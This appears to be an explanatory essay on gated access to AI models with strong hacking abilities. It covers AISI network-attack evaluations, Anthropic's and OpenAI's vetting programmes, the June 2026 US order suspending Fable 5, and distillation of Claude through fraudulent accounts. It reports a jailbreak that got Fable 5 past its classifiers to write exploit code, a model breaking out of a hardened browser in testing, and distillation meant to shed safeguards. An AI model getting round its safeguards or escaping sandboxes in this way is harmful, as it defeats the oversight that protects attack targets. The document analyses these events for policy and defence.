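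Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that AISI built. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level tasks on individual hacking skills, none of which any model could solve before April 2025.

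If each attempt had an independent 30 percent chance of success, an attacker who made five attempts would have about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But a real company might notice the first failure. AISI's network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

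A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to an AISI finding quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). It also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The April version had failed to finish Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

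OpenAI soon had a model with this ability too. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's attack simulations. OpenAI had put it on general release in late April, relying on refusals and classifiers to block most users' access to its hacking capabilities.

### Choosing firms or checking identities

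Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations it selected, under the name Project Glasswing. It named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each organisation had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

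Anthropic argued that other companies would soon have similar models and might release them without adequate safeguards, so the organisations responsible for widely used software should get a head start. A repair to Linux also protects hospitals and shops that have no access to Mythos, so a small group of partners can help many people. Anthropic can also check 200 organisations more carefully than it could check 200,000.

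But many defenders don't write the software they depend on, and they still have to find mistakes in how they set it up. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 needed them, Glasswing would have reached about one in a thousand.

OpenAI began its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity and organisations could apply for their teams. In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Most approved users get the ordinary model with fewer refusals, and those who accept further checks can ask for a specially trained version. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

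The table compares the two programmes as they stood in spring 2026.

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Anthropic selects organisations | OpenAI approves applicants, partly through automated identity checks |
| What the company checks | The harm an attack on the organisation's software could do, and how secure the organisation is | Identity, intended use and account security |
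| What users get | A model that the public can't use | Fewer refusals from a public model or, for some, a more permissive version |
| What monitoring remains | Anthropic's launch terms don't specify it; partners share lessons where they can | OpenAI monitors for misuse, still blocks malicious work such as stealing passwords, and may limit zero data retention |

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Anthropic's announcement, says it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted objective criteria and increasingly automated checks, so that its staff would not choose who got access. In a statement to Nextgov/FCW, reported in *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), it contrasted its approach with restricting advanced capabilities to a very small group of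 approved partners. It argued that broad access would let defenders move faster than attackers can adapt.

This is a good argument against a permanent elite of defenders, but OpenAI still writes the criteria and can reject applicants. According to its help pages for the programme, approval isn't automatic, and OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. A passport can't establish that ability, so somebody at OpenAI has to judge it or write software that does.

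An identity check also can't show what someone intends to do. Its main benefit may come after misuse, when a provider that knows the user's real name can impose sanctions that Microsoft could not when it sued ten unknown people. This could make verified users more careful, though it won't help if a thief is using the account.

Broader access gives thieves more accounts to steal. Suppose each approved account has a 0.1 percent chance of being stolen in a year. A programme with 200 accounts would have an average of one theft every five years, while one with 10,000 would have ten a year. OpenAI partly addressed this risk by requiring individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant login methods, starting on 1 June. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems resisted phishing.

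Both designs give Anthropic and OpenAI commercial power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A young security firm still waiting for approval might lose customers to an approved rival, even if it has better staff than the rival. Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be the best home for large projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also decide who gets access, instead of the companies that sell the models, but it would need staff who understand both hacking and AI.

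### The intrusion through a contractor

In April 2026, outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, reportedly on the day Anthropic announced the model. Choosing reputable partners offers little protection if someone can borrow or steal a contractor's login.

The outsiders could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic, unlike Meta after the LLaMA leak, could close the route they had used. It could also examine any records of their requests, change the model's safeguards and, if necessary, switch the model off. Anthropic knew who the contractor was and could hold them responsible, but it would have to identify the outsiders to penalise them.

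Anthropic could not take back any answers the outsiders had saved, and an exploit keeps working until someone patches the flaw and users install the patch. How quickly Anthropic notices an intruder therefore matters as much as whether it can shut the intruder out.

### Fable, Mythos and Astra

Glasswing was meant to be temporary. On 2 June, Anthropic said it had not yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. A week later it announced Claude Fable 5, which made the next Mythos model available to the public.

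It did this by giving up some precision. Fable 5 blocked dual-use cyber work, while approved organisations used the same model without those blocks, under the name Mythos 5. A US government order interrupted access to both versions later that month.

In August, Anthropic tried giving more defenders the results of Mythos 5 without letting them prompt it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner called Claude Security. A business customer selects its own code, the model searches it for vulnerabilities, and the customer receives a list of them with severity ratings and suggested repairs, each of which a person must approve. The customer can't ask the model to turn a vulnerability into an exploit.

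This removes the conversation in which a user could gradually steer the model towards something harmful. It is less clear how well it would stop someone from scanning code they plan to attack. Much of the world's software is open source, so anyone can copy it, and a suggested repair shows where the flaw is. The attacker would still have to write the exploit.

OpenAI brought its trusted access programme under the name Daybreak and divided it into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders, who get general models with safeguards suited to their work. Daybreak Red offers specialised models for authorised attacks and vulnerability research. Its new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was trained to be more capable as well as more permissive, so approved users now got abilities that the public version lacked.

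OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-6 Astra, much more tightly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes it as the company's first model with "Critical" hacking ability, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one expert-led test, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

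OpenAI said the public could soon use Astra, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with access through Daybreak Blue to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name them.

The public version relies heavily on refusals. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring have to catch the other 8.5 percent. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. It warned that the extra checks might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

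In April, OpenAI argued against limiting advanced capabilities to a very small group, but in September it imposed such a limit itself. The two positions are compatible if the restriction is brief and the model is much more dangerous than its predecessors. However, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI chose the group's members by objective criteria when they don't know who the members are.

By contrast, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to its strongest models on 6 October and moved Glasswing's members into the highest one. The table gives the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as of early December. A red team attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do.

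| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Studying malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks and writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
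| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A red team has to supply much more, such as professional certificates, a redacted test report, and confirmation that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Anthropic can check a certificate against a public register, but it largely has to trust the team to get permission for future tests.

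Several terms address weaknesses that earlier misusers exploited. In the two higher tiers, an organisation must confirm that it runs background checks, uses devices it controls and has phishing-resistant logins. It can add only users from the team named in its application. These measures would have made it harder to get in through a contractor's login.

Defense Access accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it accepts no API keys at all. The seven-day limit would have cut off the ShinyHunters affiliate, who used a stolen key for roughly three weeks, within a week.

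Anthropic also controls whether approved users can pass their access on. A security firm needs separate approval to use Claude for client work, and its clients can't query the model themselves. These rules would stop a reseller like the one that served a dozen unrelated scientists through one account, but only if Anthropic noticed the breach.

Anthropic requires data retention so that it can look for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption for its Mythos or Fable models can use the programme with zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic therefore cannot review past conversations with some of the users for whom it has loosened the safeguards.

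Approved users can still have requests refused. Anthropic prohibits some activities in all tiers, including extortion and physical damage, and warns that its classifiers may block permitted work. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can still use the public models and can apply again after seven days.

### What the head start achieved

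Gating makes software safer only if defenders repair flaws before attackers can find them with similar models. According to early figures, finding flaws became much easier, but repairing them remained slow.

By 22 May 2026, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to the project's first update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Anthropic didn't say how many of the partners' 10,000 had been fixed.

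Its figures for open-source software are more detailed. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the table shows what happened to the flaws the model rated as high or critical.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had carefully assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed flaws that were real | 1,587 |
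| Assessed flaws that were real and high or critical | 1,094 |

If the unassessed flaws are confirmed at the same rate as the assessed ones, the scan found nearly 3,900 real vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic estimates that it had reported 530 such flaws to the projects' maintainers, including some that nobody had checked first. The maintainers had repaired 75, or 14 percent of the reported flaws and about 2 percent of the estimated total.

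Those percentages were bound to rise, because many reports were only weeks old and Anthropic may have missed repairs that maintainers made quietly. But several maintainers said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks to repair on average. If that average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the slowest ones and makes repairs look faster than they are.

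OpenAI's programme for open-source software shows a similar drop from issues found to repairs accepted. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that by early October the programme had identified 858 issues in 41 projects and produced 263 repairs, of which maintainers had accepted 143, or one for every six issues. OpenAI develops and tests repairs before maintainers review them, which should save the maintainers time. The two companies' figures cover different projects and periods, so they can't show whose method works better.

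It is hard to know how many flaws defenders would have found without Mythos Preview. The best comparison comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A more thorough search might explain some of the difference, but such a large increase suggests that early access helped considerably.

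Organisations repairing their own code can also get a lot done with models that anyone can buy. Customers of Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of that speed to customers not having to wait for volunteers. A longer head start would therefore help most if someone also paid for maintainers' time. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI later offered defenders $1 billion in subsidised access. Credits pay for more use of models that can draft repairs, but maintainers still need time to check those repairs.

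### Whether open-weight models caught up

The head start ends once attackers can download an equally capable model. In July 2026, AISI estimated how long that takes by testing two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that they performed like the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

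The estimate depends on the kind of test. On tasks that measure individual hacking skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, a network simulation, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it had few simulations and many individual tasks. But the simulations are closer to a real attack, and Mythos Preview's result on one of them was a large part of why it seemed so dangerous.

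If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. AISI cautioned against this kind of prediction. Its comparison used closed models released up to February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. Open-weight developers might take longer to repeat such a jump than to keep up with steady progress.

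The first test after that estimate showed that a gap remained. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July. A joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), found that it performed significantly below the most recent leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model beat GLM-5.2 but failed the hardest levels of an exploit-writing test. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

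GLM-5.3 came closer at the end of August. By Z.ai's own figures, it slightly beat Fable 5 at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them. Fable 5 is a successor to Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model may have caught up at finding flaws within five months. But the figures don't show whether GLM-5.3 can complete The Last Ones, so it remains uncertain whether any open-weight model had fully matched Mythos Preview by November.

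Price won't keep many attackers away from the open-weight models. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same low price helps defenders whom neither company has approved. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project can scan it with a downloaded model without an identity check, but will have as much trouble as everyone else finding time to fix the flaws the scan reveals.

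## When a government decides who has access: the US orders of June 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI designed their own vetting programmes and chose who got in. In June 2026 the US government began making some of those choices, and one of its orders led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone for 19 days.

Until then, developers had worked with the government voluntarily. By May, all five major American developers had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware). On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that went further. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models are good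 enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for such models. A developer could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would choose those partners together with the government. The order states that this part does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

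### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, while officials were still designing the framework. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive based on export controls, which limit what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

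Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A provider may know a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, but none of these shows whether a customer in Boston is American or Canadian. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for all users, including Americans, although the rule was about foreigners. Its other models stayed available.

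Some early testers also kept access to Mythos Preview, the April version. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the networking company Cisco and Dragos, which protects industrial equipment, still had access, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had lost it. Constantin concludes that the export rule, not merit, determined who had access. But the directive named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it doesn't fully explain why ENISA lost access.

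### What the government was afraid of

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration said it feared hostile users could jailbreak the models. Its letter to Anthropic gave no details. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, its main cloud-computing backer.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code demonstrating how to exploit it. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested produced the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest models.

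If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, agreed. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics raised concerns in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Combs's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*.

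An official could reasonably worry that a technique that got past the safeguards once would also unlock abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had. That is a better argument for the order than the vulnerabilities themselves. Comparing models on the tasks in Amazon's report does not rule out this risk, because the comparison shows only that those tasks were harmless.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through. Some jailbreaks get only these probably harmless requests past the classifiers, and Anthropic says Amazon's was one of them. A universal jailbreak would be much more serious. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, although the US government, Britain's AISI and others had together spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards before the launch.

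The government may have known something else, but it published no evidence, so outsiders can't tell. Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, as the order implied, developers could hardly release any models, because no safeguard in use resists every attack. That seems correct, since testers eventually found ways past each generation of Anthropic's own classifiers.

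In response, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the technique. Such a scale would have helped officials in June. But the companies drafting it build or sell the models, and by Anthropic's account Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. A government would have more reason to trust scores assigned by someone else.

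### How access returned

The table shows how the restrictions ended. It includes GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that the government asked the company to hold back.

| Model | Restriction began | Limited access | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June, three days after release | None | 1 July, to users worldwide |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June, three days after release | 26 June, to over 100 US companies and federal agencies | Still under discussion with the government on 30 June |
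| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June, at launch | 26 June, to about 20 customers | 9 July, to the public |

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5 even though it is the same model with fewer safeguards. This makes sense because the government could go through a list of about 100 American organisations, whereas nobody could check the nationality of every Fable 5 user.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company promised the government early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and a share of its computing power for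 testing and research. It will also let officials read its misuse reports before it publishes them.

Anthropic adds that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If that judgment applied to the old safeguards, CAISI had a much better opinion of them than the letter of 12 June suggested.

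OpenAI received a request, not an order. It said its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, didn't cross the company's risk threshold, so under its own rules it could have released the model to everyone. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the administration had approved the roughly 20 first customers, whom OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI described this more mildly, saying it had told the government about the partners' participation.

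OpenAI complied but said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from businesses, defenders and partners abroad. The company accepted the limited preview as a short-term step because it thought this offered the best chance of a broader release within weeks. The public got the model 13 days later, after the administration approved the release, according to Quartz.

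How voluntary this was is debatable. OpenAI could have refused, but the government had switched off a competitor's model two weeks earlier. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A company that has seen this happen will probably treat the next request much like an order, especially if it is preparing to go public, as both companies were.

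### The trusted-partner list

In July, the arrangement seemed to be becoming permanent. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. One of them said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner that received a future release. A White House official denied this and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

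One of CNBC's sources also said the approvals would come from Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the administration had launched that week. The executive order assigns Gold Eagle to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. The order covers the choice of partners in a separate section, and only as part of the voluntary framework. If Gold Eagle did approve customers, the order doesn't describe that role.

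Officials finished the framework by 1 August but didn't publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials showed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release it, arguing that secrecy helps the largest developers, who know what the government will look for, while everyone else has to guess.

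The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status in September as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, although nobody outside the administration, including customers, knew how the programme worked. A security firm that fails one of Anthropic's reviews can read the requirements and apply again, but a firm missing from the government's list may not know whether anyone considered it.

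By December, the government seems to have a narrower role than CNBC's sources had expected. It takes part in every review for Specialized Access, the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, but the two-day target for Defense Access leaves officials little time to approve each applicant.

Officials also tried to control which foreign governments could test American models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the United States had reviewed them. The White House had dropped the request by mid-October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). If the request had stood, the public might have waited longer for independent results like AISI's on Mythos Preview.

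The administration's most recent steps concern how companies supervise their own models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the announced milestones covers who gets early access to a model.

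### Why the order worked within a day

Anthropic received the directive late on a Friday and had shut off both models by Saturday. Every request to the models passed through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran, so those servers only had to stop accepting those requests. Restoring access was similarly simple because Anthropic still had the weights.

If Anthropic had instead published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the government could still have ordered it three days later to take the file down, and told American hosting companies to stop running the model. Neither step would have affected a copy already downloaded to a computer in Seoul. Meta's takedown notice to GitHub, for example, didn't stop people from sharing LLaMA by torrent. A government could also make it a crime to use the model. Banks and hospitals would obey, but the attackers the law was meant to stop probably wouldn't.

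A government that fears a downloadable model therefore has to act before publication, when it knows least about how people will use the model. With a hosted model it can wait for evidence, because an order issued after release can still cut off access. But a mistaken order takes effect just as quickly as a justified one. If Stamos and Anthropic are right about Amazon's report, the government deprived defenders of a useful tool for 19 days without making anyone safer. A mistaken order against a published model would have done much less damage, since most people could have ignored the order.

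An order to an American company also doesn't reach its foreign rivals. While Fable 5 was unavailable, anyone could have used Kimi K2.7 for the tasks in Amazon's report. Its successor, Kimi K3, appeared in July. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, called it "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the AI race by slowing itself down. But AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking, so restricting those models could still hinder attackers at the most difficult tasks.

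### Does structured access centralise power?

Solaiman worried that closed models concentrate power in a few companies. The events of June showed that a government can direct those companies. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, told Combs that a few people would soon control the technology "without democratic transparency and accountability".

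Shevlane anticipated this criticism in 2022 and gave several replies. One used the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom and a power. People who download a model gain the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how others use it. A woman whose neighbour makes sexual deepfakes of her gains nothing from being able to run the same image generator. To give her some say, a society needs rules about the generator's use and a way to enforce them, and publishing the weights makes enforcement harder.

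This reply is sound but incomplete, because Hohfeld's scheme also includes immunity, which means that someone else lacks the power to change your position. People with downloaded weights may not gain power over others, but in practice they have something close to immunity. Their government can forbid them to use the model, but no company or foreign official can switch it off. Fable 5's users had no such protection. A German company that had built a product on the model in its first three days lost it overnight, with no part in the decision.

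Shevlane's second reply was that making a technology widely available doesn't necessarily make power more equal. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but police officers benefit most because the law lets them arrest people. Similarly, an employee can't just start using AI surveillance software to monitor the boss.

Hacking models fit this argument fairly well. If everyone could download a model like Mythos 5, intelligence agencies and large companies would have the most computers to run it on and the most skilled staff to direct it. A rural clinic might gain little and face more attacks. But weaker parties can benefit without matching stronger ones. If a downloaded model finds half the flaws in a volunteer's open-source project, the project is safer, and nobody can take the model away during a political dispute.

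### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Shevlane also suggested that structured access could restrain the powerful, because a provider can refuse to serve a government that wants to use AI for political repression. Anthropic tested a milder version of this idea in its dispute with the Pentagon.

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a step that a federal judge later called "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued. The litigation was still pending in late June, when the administration approved Mythos 5 for a group that included federal agencies.

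Both sides have good arguments. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but if Anthropic's terms of service decide what soldiers may do, people whom voters didn't elect and can't remove are setting the rules. On the other hand, businesses may generally decline work they object to, and a limit on surveillance can protect citizens from their own government.

The Pentagon can buy from a company other than Anthropic, or run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no provider can refuse its requests. Anthropic's refusal therefore caused some delay and perhaps some loss of quality, but didn't give the company a veto over military policy. The refusal would be harder to defend if Anthropic had the only model that could do something the country urgently needed.

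The dispute also shows that a provider's control over its model is less secure than it looks. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, but the government could cancel contracts and discourage other customers, and in June it stopped the company from offering its best models. There is no public evidence that the dispute influenced the June order. But because the government gave Anthropic no detailed reasons, the government can't easily show that the order wasn't retaliation.

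### Access under public rules

Shevlane's most important reply was that under structured access, governments rather than companies could set the standards for who may use which capabilities, much as they forbid shops from selling alcohol to children.

The government's intervention in June worked differently from alcohol law. A shopkeeper can read the law before opening the shop, check a customer's age, and challenge a fine in court. Anthropic received a letter that took effect immediately, didn't explain the danger, and depended on a fact about users that the company couldn't check. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, said of OpenAI's restricted launch: "No law. No process. No oversight."

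Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. OpenAI wants a repeatable process for future releases. Both companies would benefit from predictable rules, and large developers can afford to comply more easily than small ones, so their support doesn't prove that any particular rule would be good. But customers and smaller developers also need predictable rules.

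The best argument for a fast, secret order is that a real emergency may require one. If someone were using a universal jailbreak to attack hospitals, the government shouldn't have to hold a hearing before acting, and publishing the details would help other attackers. A law could let officials suspend a model at once but make the order expire after, say, a week unless they gave their reasons to a judge allowed to see classified evidence. Under such a rule, someone independent could have compared Amazon's findings with GPT-5.5's existing abilities well before the end of June.

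The law would also need to define whom an order can exclude. Anthropic now requires identity documents from individuals applying for Defense Access, which gives it information it lacked in June. If the government issued the same directive again, Anthropic could probably remove only the foreigners and keep the verified Americans. Americans would then lose less, so they might oppose the order less.

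People outside the US who depend on American models also have no vote on rules made in Washington, however democratic those rules are. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, and to fine those that don't comply. But it can't make an American company serve ENISA when American law forbids it. A European agency that wants a model the US government can't switch off therefore needs one made outside the US, or weights it can run itself.

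## Copying or stealing a model: distillation campaigns and the security of weights

When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, the company could comply within a day because nobody else had the model's weights. If someone stole them, Anthropic would lose all five powers over the stolen copy.

The thief would also get a less restricted model than Anthropic's paying customers do. The classifiers that restrict Fable 5 are separate programs on Anthropic's servers, so the stolen weights would come without them and work more like Mythos 5.

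A competitor can also use distillation to copy part of what a model does without access to its weights. It sends the hosted model many requests, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. The original model's provider has no control over the new one.

### What the answers give away

In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, said Anthropic had also seen improvements from doing this, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

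A student model learns more if it also gets the teacher's reasoning. The reasoning behind a programming solution, for example, shows how to break similar problems into steps, not just what works in one case. Models like Claude write out this reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and most of the campaigns Anthropic has described tried to collect it. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, and then train the student to score higher.

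Word probabilities also help the student model learn from the teacher. If the teacher gives "Canberra" a 90 percent chance of being the next word and "Sydney" 8 percent, the student learns how plausible each one is, while the text alone shows only "Canberra". Bucknall and Trager wanted researchers to have these probabilities, so a provider that follows their advice has a reason to check who the researchers are.

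The student learns only from the teacher's answers, without receiving its weights or training data. Safeguards carry over less reliably than skills. Training on Claude's answers can't reproduce a separate classifier. A student could learn to refuse from examples of Claude refusing, but the developer can leave them out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) therefore describes it as unlikely that models built this way keep the original's safeguards. Their developers can add their own safety training.

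Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report said the company's own research had found that distillation can contribute to dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject, because better reasoning helps with almost any task. Anthropic didn't give figures, so outsiders can't tell how large this effect is. If it is large, a provider has to refuse dangerous questions and also stop competitors from collecting harmless answers in bulk.

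The usage quotas that Shevlane proposed in 2022 help against distillation because a student model learns very little from a single answer. If a competitor needs a million answers and each account can get 1,000 a month, collecting them would take 83 years with one account but only a month with a thousand accounts.

### Looking for coordination

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, with over 16 million exchanges in total. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the laboratories went through resellers.

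The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The content wasn't suspicious by itself either. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which plenty of office workers might write. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

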